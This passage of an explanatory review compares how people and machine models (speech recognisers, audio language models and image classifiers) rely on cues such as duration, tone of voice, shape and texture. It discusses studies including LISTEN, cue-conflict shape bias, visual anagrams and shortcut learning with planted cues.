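A study of Dutch came closer to such a search. Dutch speakers often weaken or drop a /t/ at the end of a word in conversation, and *Predicting human perception and ASR classification of word-final [t]* examined which properties of the sound led people and a recogniser to judge the /t/ present. Both generally used the closure, burst and hissing noise typical of /t/. The recogniser was less sensitive to faint versions of these cues, such as a weak burst, and vibration of the vocal folds misled it. The recordings were natural, so synthesis can't explain the similarities. But the study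 didn't vary one cue while holding the others fixed, so a property that predicted the recogniser's answers may only have accompanied the one that caused them.

Tuttösí and colleagues held the words fixed and varied the speed. They built a speech synthesiser that slows down only around words with long vowels, such as "peel", and played its speech to 56 native French speakers and to Whisper. In sentences with one test word, the French speakers misheard 60% of the long-vowel words at normal speed and 30% with targeted slowing. Slowing the whole sentence also helped with those words, but raised errors on short-vowel words such as "pill" from 17% to 30%.

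Whisper responded differently. It got 21.4% of the test words wrong at normal speed and 16.4% when the whole sentence was slower, while targeted slowing barely helped. At normal speed, 29% of its mistakes were words outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel", but with any kind of slowing that share rose to between 68% and 77%. Tuttösí and colleagues conclude that Whisper does not use duration as people do when words are difficult.

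However, the people in this comparison were listening to a foreign language. Native speakers had ignored speed when the vowels were clear, so Whisper may be more like them in being unaffected by targeted slowing. The result shows that Whisper uses timing differently from French learners of English, but an equivalent test with native listeners would be needed to tell whether it also differs from them.

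### Batteries of distortions

Researchers can also damage speech in many ways, rather than varying one cue precisely, and compare how quickly people and recognisers fail. An early example is Lippmann and Carlson's *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability* (1997). People readily understand speech with everything above 3 kilohertz or everything below 1 kilohertz removed, but recognisers trained on the full range did far worse on such speech. Those recognisers apparently depended on having all the cues, whereas people can switch between redundant ones.

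Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran a series of standard hearing experiments on several then state-of-the-art recognisers. Some systems behaved like people in some tests, but all differed from people in how they used three properties of speech. The first was periodicity, the regular repetition that vibrating vocal folds give to the sound. The second was temporal fine structure, the rapid oscillation within each band of frequencies, as opposed to the slower rise and fall of its loudness (the envelope). The third was spectral invariance, or how recognition holds up when the spectrum changes. They conclude that none of the systems could stand in for a human listener, but they also noticed that newer and more accurate systems tended to match people better.

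Adolfi and colleagues found more agreement. They tested convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks, which process a recording step by step and carry information forward. The distortions cut speech into short pieces and altered each piece:

- *Shuffling* puts the samples within each piece in random order. People and recognisers both got worse as the pieces grew, and neither could recognise anything once they were about 2 milliseconds long.
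- *Reversal* plays each piece backwards. People understand speech perfectly with pieces of 5 to 50 milliseconds and partly with pieces of more than 100, and the recognisers' accuracy closely followed this pattern.
- *Time warping* speeds speech up or slows it down. People cope up to a factor of three or four, and get worse faster when speech is compressed than when it is stretched. So did the recognisers.

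They also made chimeras, which combine the envelopes of speech with the fine structure of noise, or the other way round. With more frequency bands, people understand the first kind better and the second kind worse. The recognisers showed the same pattern, which seems to contradict Weerts and colleagues' finding about fine structure.

The different standards of comparison may explain this. Adolfi and colleagues took human curves from earlier publications and checked by eye whether the systems' results followed the same general shape across many settings of each distortion. Two observers can both improve as the number of bands grows and still differ greatly in how many bands they need. The systems tested may also have differed.

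A shared accuracy curve is also limited evidence that a model and people use the same cues. If reversing 50-millisecond pieces of speech doesn't lower an observer's accuracy, the observer doesn't need the order of events within those pieces. Two observers that don't need this order may still rely on different parts of the remaining information.

Under some conditions, people's understanding recovers after speech has been badly damaged, but none of the systems recovered where people did. One of the distortions, called repackaging, compresses speech and then inserts silence between the pieces, which might undo part of the harm from the compression. In one example, a piece lasting 250 milliseconds is compressed to a third of its length and followed by 167 milliseconds of silence, which restores the original pace. This could help a listener who depends on the overall rhythm, even though the silence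 adds no information about any consonant or vowel.

The recognisers in these batteries date from 2021 and 2022, and current ones may behave differently, given the trend that Weerts and colleagues noticed. A newer test used whispering, which removes vocal fold vibration and therefore periodicity and pitch. People adapt well to whispered speech. Tuttösí and colleagues cite work showing that Mandarin listeners, who normally identify tones by pitch, quickly switch to duration and loudness.

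*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that four dictation systems, including Qwen and Zoom, left out 26% to 32% of whispered words, while every other system left out at most 3%. In a second collection of recordings, all the systems had error rates between 0.8% and 2.5% on normal speech, so accuracy on normal speech did not reveal the problem with whispered speech.

Most of the words missing from Qwen's transcripts of whispered speech were lost before the sound reached it, so they aren't evidence that it relies on voicing. The researchers ran Qwen behind a separate program that detects when someone is speaking, and when they made this detector less strict, the share of missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. The other three of those four recognisers run on their owners' servers, where outsiders can't separate the detector from the recogniser. A test of cue reliance applies to the whole system,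 and finding which part is responsible takes a further experiment.

### Comparing models with listeners of different languages

People become attuned to the sounds of their native language and find some foreign contrasts hard to hear. A model that uses the same cues as people should show the same effect. Millet, Jurov and Dunbar (2019) tested this with an ABX task in *Comparing unsupervised speech learning directly to human performance in speech perception*. Listeners heard three made-up words, A, B and then X, and decided whether X was more like A or B. One of A and B had an English vowel and the other a French vowel. There were 112 such triplets, and the final sample had 63 English speakers and 55 French speakers.

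The models had learned from about 34 hours of English or French audiobooks without transcripts. They can't answer a question, so Millet and colleagues measured the distance $d$ between the models' internal descriptions of the sounds. If A is the correct answer, they calculated

$$\delta = d(B,X) - d(A,X)$$

and counted the model as right when $\delta$ was positive. A larger $\delta$ means that the triplet should be easier, which gives a prediction for each triplet as well as an overall score.

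People got 72% right, while the English model scored 88.4% and the French model 86.6%. The standard acoustic measurements fed into the models scored 81.2% on their own, without any learning, so a system can beat people on this task without knowing either language. The conditions were also unequal, because people had to remember the sounds across half-second gaps and the models did not.

On individual triplets, the English model's $\delta$ values fitted English speakers better and the French model's fitted French speakers better. The models therefore showed a native-language effect, but it differed from the human one. English speakers were better than French speakers at some contrasts, such as telling the vowel of "cut" from a French /a/, and the models did not reproduce the overall pattern of confusions.

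Dunbar (2020) later helped produce a larger benchmark for such comparisons, with 91 American listeners' answers to English and French contrasts from natural read speech. Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result for wav2vec 2.0, which showed a general native-language effect for Hindi and English but did not resemble people on finer distinctions within Hindi. In both studies, a summary measure suggested human-like perception, but results on specific contrasts did not.

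### Compensation for tone in Mandarin

McMurray and Jongman argued that listeners interpret fricative cues relative to their context. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0 does something similar with tones. In Mandarin, the pitch pattern of a syllable can change the word. For example, "ba" means "to take" with a low falling tone (Tone 3) and "dad" with a high falling tone (Tone 4). After a syllable that ends high, Tone 3 starts higher than usual and so sounds more like Tone 4. Listeners allow for this, as an earlier study found using a 14-step continuum between the two tones. They identified the syllable as Tone 3 more often after a syllable that ended high and as Tone 4 more often after one that ended low. Their answers fell in between when there was no context.

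Kirby and colleagues made about 13,700 continua of this kind from recordings of 40 speakers, because a model gives identical responses to identical files. They compared two versions of wav2vec 2.0. One had only been pre-trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, a method called self-supervised learning. The other had been trained further to transcribe Mandarin, with 178 hours of labelled speech. For each sound $X$, they measured how close its internal representation was to the two ends of its continuum:

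$$\text{sim}(X, T4) = 1 - \frac{D(X,T4)}{D(X,T4) + D(X,T3)}$$

where $D$ is a distance. If the model compensated, a sound in the middle of the continuum would move towards Tone 3 after a high-ending syllable and towards Tone 4 after a low-ending one.

The pre-trained version showed no such movement in any layer. The version trained to transcribe showed a small movement, but it did not follow the human pattern. Tone 1 and Tone 2 both end high and affect listeners similarly, whereas in the model, Tone 2's effect was more like that of Tone 4, which ends low.

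Kirby and colleagues also trained small classifiers to identify the tone from the model's activity. These were up to 99% accurate on natural syllables, and in one layer of the transcribing model their answers to the continua looked roughly like people's. For syllables without context, however, their answers did not change smoothly from one tone to the other along the continuum as people's do, and with the transcribing model they strongly favoured Tone 4 whatever the pitch. This test may be partly unfair to the model, because the classifiers were trained on syllables taken from full utterances but then had to label syllables the model had processed alone.

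Such models may still be able to compensate. Kirby and colleagues cite earlier studies in which wav2vec 2.0 responded to context for English consonants, and they suggest that tone may be harder because so many other things affect pitch. They also measured representations rather than transcripts, so a recogniser could still combine the tone with its context later, when it chooses a word.

### Words against tone of voice

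Audio language models answer questions about a recording, including how the speaker feels. They have two quite different cues to emotion, the words and the tone of voice, and in everyday speech these often agree. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, separated them in a benchmark called LISTEN, which has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions:

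- Neutral words: a sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones.
- Matching cues: words and tone that express the same emotion.
- Conflicting cues: sarcastic lines from television. If the model gets only a transcript, the correct answer is the emotion that the words express. If it gets the recording, with or without a transcript, the correct answer is the emotion behind the words.
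- No words: laughs, sighs and similar sounds.

In the first three conditions, the models received a transcript, the recording or both. The table gives the accuracy of two of the six models. The last column is the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Condition | Input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni-30B | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | Transcript | 96.6% | 85.4% | 100% |
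| Neutral words | Recording | 34.9% | 29.3% | 16.9% |
| Neutral words | Both | 41.7% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Matching cues | Transcript | 38.8% | 38.7% | 26.5% |
| Matching cues | Recording | 37.6% | 42.4% | 26.5% |
| Matching cues | Both | 40.2% | 43.1% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting cues | Transcript | 31.8% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Conflicting cues | Recording | 36.9% | 37.4% | 39.0% |
| Conflicting cues | Both | 42.6% | 39.1% | 39.0% |
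| No words | Recording | 15.7% | 21.0% | 32.6% |

The 96.6% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because "neutral" is the correct answer to every transcript in that condition. A model that always answers "neutral" would score 100%. To allow for such habits, Chen and colleagues calculated the score a model would get by giving its usual mix of answers at random:

$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

where $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$ and $q_i$ is how often that answer is correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on neutral transcripts, this is also 96.6%, so its high score is no evidence that it understood anything. On recordings of the same sentences, the baseline is 12.8% and the model scored 34.9%, so the tone of voice did affect its answers.

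Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe rather than listen. The matching condition supports this, since replacing the transcript with a recording added the tone of voice but hardly changed the scores. Another model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 34.0% on recordings of neutral sentences, but only 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The recordings already contained the same words, so the transcript added no information about the emotion, yet it made the model less likely to answer according to the tone.

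The conflicting condition is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers shifted towards "ridicule" and "frustration" when it had a recording rather than a transcript, which suggests that it wasn't following the words alone. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models detect sarcasm but can't identify the emotion behind it. Most scores in this condition were below the 39% a model would get by always giving the most common answer, and accuracy doesn't show how many of the mistakes followed the literal words. To find out, a researcher would have to count the answers that agreed with the words and those that agreed with the tone.

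The benchmark also does not show how far the models are from people. Chen and colleagues did not set out to test whether models imitate human processing, and they collected no new answers from listeners. Their claim that people go by tone when they hear sarcasm comes from earlier research. The clips last 3.5 seconds on average and have no surrounding conversation, so people might find some of them difficult too.

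## Testing image classifiers with conflicting or suppressed cues

Tests with conflicting cues can distinguish observers that have the same accuracy. In the two-cue example, the observer that uses both cues follows cue 1 on 50% of the conflict items, while the other two follow it on 100% and 0%. Even a short test shows the difference, since the two-cue observer would follow cue 1 on all of ten conflict items only about once in a thousand tests. Researchers have tested audio models with speech in which the words conflict with the tone of voice, and the best-known test of image classifiers uses images in which an object's shape conflicts with its surface texture.

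### Shape against texture

Some results suggested that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, rather than by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as many researchers had assumed. One network could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, yet it had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. This showed that small local details are informative, but not that ordinary networks rely on them.

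In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings. Four standard networks recognised these much less well than people did. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because the texture was missing.

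The next experiment therefore kept both cues but made them conflict. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The sources were 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 combinations of 16 shape and 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200 in which the cues conflicted.

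Ten people labelled the pictures by clicking on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
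| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers told another ten people to ignore texture, and this group gave almost the same answers as the first. Ten more people tried to ignore shape but still showed a substantial shape bias. People therefore seem to have relied on shape by default, rather than because they guessed that the experimenters wanted them to.

Geirhos and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on pictures given the textures of random paintings, so the networks' design alone did not determine their preference for texture.

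### What the ratio hides

Shape bias excludes every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture. A model that gives 30 shape answers and 10 texture answers to 1,280 pictures has a shape bias of 75%, and so does a model that gives 750 and 250. The first model named neither cue on 1,240 pictures, so it can hardly use shape. Its score is also much less certain because it is based on only 40 usable answers. The 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the second model, which gave 1,000 usable answers.

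A model's shape bias can rise even when it gives fewer shape answers. If it goes from 250 shape and 750 texture answers to 150 shape and 50 texture answers, its shape bias rises from 25% to 75%.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe what is probably a real case of this. They reduced the numerical precision of trained ResNets in steps, from 32 bits to 2. The networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but their shape bias on the conflict pictures rose. On a test that scores shape and texture separately, the networks got worse at using both.

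The score also depends on which answers the network may give. Kim and colleagues report that when convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape of the conflict pictures 4% of the time on average and the texture 21%. These averages correspond to a shape bias of 16%. When the networks could choose only among the test's own categories, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

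Kim and colleagues object to the restricted list because a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for recognising a cat. The objection is fair, but the people in the original experiment also had only 16 options. Giving the networks a thousand options would introduce the kind of mismatch that Firestone warned about. Reporting the shares of shape, texture and other answers separately would solve more of the problem than changing the list.

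### Were both cues visible?

A conflict test measures preference only if the observer can recognise both cues. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in samples of the 1,280 pictures. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also agreed with one another much less about texture (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups, was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape).

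People in the original experiment may therefore have ignored many textures because they couldn't identify them, so the 95.9% figure probably overstates how strongly people prefer shape when both cues are clear. The difference between people and networks still needs an explanation, since they labelled the same pictures and people mostly answered by shape while networks mostly answered by texture.

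Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. Colours and bits of outline come with it, so an answer that counts as texture may come from one of those.
- The transferred texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture category a larger share of the picture.
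- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Good evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose consistently without any change to the models, and by about as much as training on stylised pictures had raised it in other networks.

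Geirhos and colleagues had also tried conflict pictures without background texture, which they made by cutting silhouettes out of texture photographs. People still preferred shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with the style-transfer pictures. The researchers found these results harder to interpret because shape and texture were less distinct in the cut-outs. A figure such as 22% therefore describes a network's answers to pictures made in one particular way.

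### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced conflict with suppression. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four edited versions of each:

- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges.
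- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names, which avoided possible bias from icons. Twelve networks labelled the same pictures. The table gives accuracy on each edited version as a share of the observer's accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
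|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |

All of these observers scored between 93% and 97% on the original photographs, so those scores did not reveal the differences in the local shape column. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

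The standard ResNet-50 clearly needed something that the 6 × 6 shuffle destroyed. A network that used only fine texture should have scored higher, because texture survives inside each piece. But comparing the columns is risky, because the edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Like von Osten's smaller blinders, the filter blocked only part of the cue, and a stronger filter might have lowered the network's accuracy more.

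Comparing observers within a column is safer, since they were all tested with the same edits. With smoothing, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%. By this measure, the network depends much more than people do on texture, or on some kind of fine detail, even if it depends still more on local shape. The choice of photographs could also affect the results, because most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These may contain unusually clear versions of the cues that such a network uses.

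Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on aerial, satellite and medical images. Those trained on aerial and satellite images lost much of their accuracy without texture, and most of those trained on medical images lost much of theirs without colour. The networks had the same design, so the differences came from the data and the task.

### Preference and dependence

Conflict measures preference and suppression measures dependence, so a single model can give opposite impressions on the two tests.

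Suppose that a model adds up the evidence from shape ($S$) and texture ($T$) as

$$\text{score} = 2S + 3T$$

Suppose a model calculates a score by adding three times its texture cue to twice its shape cue. Each cue is +1 if it points to the right category, −1 if it points to the wrong one and 0 if it is missing. The model answers correctly whenever the score is positive. An ordinary picture scores 5. The score is 2 without texture and 3 without shape, so the model is still right, and suppressing either cue alone doesn't reveal any dependence on it. When shape and texture conflict, the model always follows texture, so its shape bias is 0%.

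Conversely, a model can have a high shape bias and still depend heavily on texture. It might follow an object's outline whenever the outline is visible and use texture otherwise. Conflict pictures have visible outlines, so its shape bias would be 100%. But if the outline is hidden in 70% of ordinary photographs, the model would have to guess on those once the texture was removed. With two categories, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 65%.

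People show a milder version of this pattern. They almost always chose shape over texture in the conflict pictures, but kept 96.5% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the 3 × 3 grid. They may prefer to use the overall shape but still be able to recognise most objects from their parts without it.

The results for ResNet-50 are therefore compatible, since the model can prefer texture when cues conflict and still keep 80% of its accuracy when a filter weakens the texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that its apparent preference for texture may have been a response to local shape that style transfer copied along with the texture. This is plausible, but their suppression test doesn't show whether it is correct. A direct test would need conflict pictures in which local shape matches one category and texture, without any pieces of outline, matches another.

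Which test is more useful depends on what a researcher wants to predict. A model's preference between cues predicts how it will classify images in which those cues conflict, such as a familiar object with an unusual surface. To predict how well it will classify images that lack a cue, such as blurred or badly lit photographs, a researcher can measure how much the model depends on that cue.

### Testing each cue alone

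Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate pictures. Shape pictures are white contours on a black background. Texture pictures are made of rearranged patches from inside an object, so none of its outline remains. The 6,000 pictures cover 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

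The network can choose any ImageNet label, and the score depends on where it ranks the right one:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$. A picture scores 1 if the correct label is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/100 if it is hundredth. Shape and texture have separate sensitivity scores, so a model that is poor at both no longer looks the same as one that is good at both.

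Kim and colleagues also calculate a preference by dividing each sensitivity by the sum of the two. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, texture's share was 49%, compared with 77% on the original conflict pictures. They take this as support for Burgert and colleagues. But the cues in Kim and colleagues' pictures never conflict, so the 49% doesn't measure which cue the model would follow if they did. The model that computes $2S + 3T$ would recognise either cue alone and score as balanced, even though it follows texture in every conflict.

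The balance between shape and texture sensitivity also depends on the categories tested. Shape sensitivity comes from objects such as hourglasses, and texture sensitivity from objects such as strawberries, so a different selection could favour either cue. The separate sensitivities are more useful than the balance because they show how well a model can use each cue.

### The same pieces in a different arrangement

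Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to test directly whether a model uses the arrangement of an object's parts, which the earlier tests did not do. They used an image generator to make pictures from 16 square pieces that could be rearranged to show something else. For example, the pieces of a wolf could be rearranged into an elephant. The 72 pairs of pictures were drawn from nine animal categories.

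A model scores a point only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly, which would happen about 1.2% of the time if it guessed. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model that ignored their arrangement would give the same answer to both and score zero. Local clues might still appear where the pieces meet, so the researchers tested networks that can only examine small patches. These networks labeled between one and four pairs correctly, which suggests that the joins do not reveal the answer.

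Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in this ability. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 76.4% on ImageNet, and another, SigLIP, trained on pictures paired with text, scored 75.0%. The first got 17 of the 72 anagram pairs right, while SigLIP got 56.

Shape bias was also a poor guide. Doshi and colleagues examined three methods that raise it:

- training on stylised pictures;
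- adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to cause mistakes;
- keeping only the most active units in each layer of a network.

All three raised shape bias substantially but did little or nothing to improve performance on the anagrams. With only 72 pairs, the test could miss a gain of a few points, but not one as large as the gain in shape bias. Across all 86 models, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so they are not interchangeable.

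A network can apparently become less responsive to texture without becoming better at using whole shapes. It might rely on short stretches of contour instead, which would fit the results on local shape. This possibility also weakens one argument for REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by showing that it measured higher shape preferences in networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape, including stylised training. The anagram results cast doubt on whether such training has that effect, at least for whole shapes.

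### Are edited pictures too unfamiliar?

Every test in this section uses pictures unlike those the networks were trained on. A network may fail on a shuffled photograph because it relied on the outline, or because its training photographs had no sharp joins between pieces. If every unusual edit lowers a network's accuracy by 20 points, a researcher who tests one cue at a time will conclude that the network depends on all of them.

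Pfungst avoided this problem by keeping the blinders on Hans in both conditions. The equivalent test for pictures compares two equally strange edits, only one of which removes the cue. The standard ResNet-50 lost just 8% of its accuracy on greyscale pictures, which shows that editing alone need not reduce accuracy much, but greyscale is a much milder change than shuffling.

The objection that test pictures are strange applies less to conflict pictures, because both cues appear in the same picture. If the strangeness only made a network answer at random more often, it would add roughly equal numbers of shape and texture answers and pull the shape bias towards 50%, so it could not produce a strong preference for texture. However, style transfer may damage outlines more than textures, which would favour texture even in a network that relies equally on both cues in ordinary photographs.

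Another reply is to use pictures that the networks can recognise. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks on REFINED-BIAS, where the networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, far more than in the original conflict pictures. But this is partly because Kim and colleagues chose categories with distinctive shapes or textures, so the results may not apply to objects that have neither.

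The anagrams address the problem differently, by using the same pieces and the same generator for both pictures in a pair. High scores are convincing evidence that a model uses the arrangement of parts, because unfamiliarity can't help it tell a wolf from an elephant. Low scores are more ambiguous, because a network might use that arrangement in photographs but fail to recognise a painted wolf.

Unfamiliarity can also distort comparisons between networks. Modern training often masks or mixes parts of pictures, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may help networks handle similar edits in a test. The modern ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 28% for the standard one, but this may only be because the modern network was more used to broken-up pictures.

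The best way to guard against an edit's side effects is to remove the same cue in several unrelated ways. Burgert and colleagues did this when they compared photographs with aerial and medical images. They disrupted shape by both shuffling and rotating pieces of the image, and suppressed texture with both the filter and an ordinary blur. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that a side effect of one edit produced them.

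### Training on a simulated infancy

Researchers can also try to change which cues a network relies on. Newborns have blurred, low-contrast vision with little colour, whereas networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would rely more on shape if its training began with images degraded to resemble early human vision.

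The researchers combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and applied them, in order of age, to the training pictures. Early in training, a program blurred each picture, faded its colours and deleted its weaker spatial frequencies, the patterns of light and dark that make up an image. These changes became weaker as training went on. The test pictures were always sharp.

The researchers tried different settings for how quickly vision matured and how severe the early limits were, and chose three that balanced accuracy and shape bias differently. They made this choice on a small collection of 280,000 pictures, partly by looking at shape bias itself, so the results there could have been lucky. They then used the same settings on 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories without further tuning:

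- A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%.
- The setting that favoured accuracy gave a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%.
- The balanced setting gave a shape bias of 83%, with accuracy 4.3 points below ordinary training.
- The setting that favoured shape gave a shape bias of 90%, close to the human figure.

The network with 70% shape bias has more human-like preferences than the one with 34%, but is only two points more accurate. Increasing shape bias therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, although further increases did.

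Most of the change came from limiting contrast, which on its own gave a shape bias of 73%. Blur alone, the main focus of earlier work, gave 41%. A network given the same range of limits in random order developed a weaker shape bias than one that followed the human sequence. These comparisons support the method, but the training only roughly imitates infancy, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that it recreates what infants see.

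The conflict pictures alone could not show whether the networks had learned to use whole shapes, so Lu and colleagues also tested them on 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures named it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. The best network with simulated infancy was much better at using overall shape, but it still named the hidden shape in only 36.2% of the pictures. It named the surrounding scene in 20.1%, compared with about 60% for other models.

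## Training models on data with planted cues

An ordinary network's answers to edited pictures are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly which cues predicted the labels in its training photographs. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the training data themselves. They plant two cues that each predict the label, train a network, and test it on pictures that contain only one of the cues or in which the cues conflict. Because they know how reliable each cue was during training, they can measure directly how much the network relies on each one and investigate why training favoured one over the other.

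### Symbols and patterns

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made black-and-white pictures of 30 × 30 pixels in three classes. One cue was a pattern of 27 scattered pixels, spread evenly in the first class, gathered in the centre in the second and in a corner in the third. The other was a set of three small symbols at random positions: one plus sign and two crosses, two plus signs and one cross, or three plus signs. Either cue was enough to identify the class.

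They trained simple networks on 22,500 pictures and tested them on 7,500 new ones. These are the average accuracies over five runs for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units:

| Training pictures | Tested with both cues | Tested with pattern only | Tested with symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.46% | 96.17% | 33.26% |
| Pattern only | 79.18% | 99.25% | 33.48% |
| Symbols only | 67.93% | 38.69% | 100% |
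| Both cues, 23% of patterns wrong | 96.31% | 77.38% | 85.01% |

The network trained on both cues scored 97.46% when both were present, but with only the symbols it did no better than guessing (33%). The third row shows that the same kind of network could learn the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue. This control matters because a network may ignore a cue simply because it can't use it. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, trained networks on single cues and on combinations, and found that some designs could not learn shape, while others could but were biased towards colour and texture.

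The chance score on symbols alone has another possible explanation. Symbols at random positions look like an evenly spread pattern, so the network might have put all of those pictures in the first class and still have used the symbols in ordinary pictures. A conflict test rules this out. The same network scored 75.61% on pictures with both cues, 23% of which had the wrong pattern. If it was as accurate as before on the other 77%, it was right on only about 2% of the conflict pictures, so it followed the pattern on almost all of them.

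Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that this happened because the pattern was easier to learn. Training on the pattern alone took 95 passes through the data on average, and training on the symbols alone took 849. With both cues, training finished after 46 passes, long before the network would have learned the symbols.

When the pattern became less reliable (last row), the network used both cues and scored 87.09% on new pictures with the same share of wrong patterns. Using only the symbols would have given 100%, but training stopped after about 70 passes. Making the easy cue unreliable therefore led the network to learn the harder one, though not to rely on it alone.

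### Why one cue wins

In their account of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new data of the same kind, and fewer still work when conditions change. The rule a network learns depends on its design, its training data, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and the method of reducing it. Design can rule out a shortcut. The simple network in their toy example learned to tell stars from moons by position, which a convolutional network could not have done.

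The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, gives a network little reason to learn a second cue once the first one works. For a logistic regression, each training example changes the weight of cue $k$ by

$$\Delta b_k = \eta\,(y-p)\,x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the cue's value, $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on the right answer, $p$ is the probability the model gives to answer 1, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Before training, $p$ is 0.5 and the error $y-p$ is 0.5 when the right answer is 1. Once the first cue has raised $p$ to 0.95, the error is 0.05, so each example changes the second cue's weight by only a tenth as much as it did at the start. Geirhos and colleagues note a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts it equally well.

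The cue that a network learns first therefore has an advantage, so it matters what makes a cue quick to learn. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on pictures of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures with every combination of these features. A network that used only colour would score 100% on these pictures when colour determined the right answer and 33.3% when any other cue did, because each colour appeared equally often with each of the three shapes, sizes and orientations.

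All three kinds of network scored close to 100% for colour, with little variation over ten random starts. Two seemed to use only colour. The third, a ResNet, also used size, shape and orientation a little, in that order. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, size took its place.

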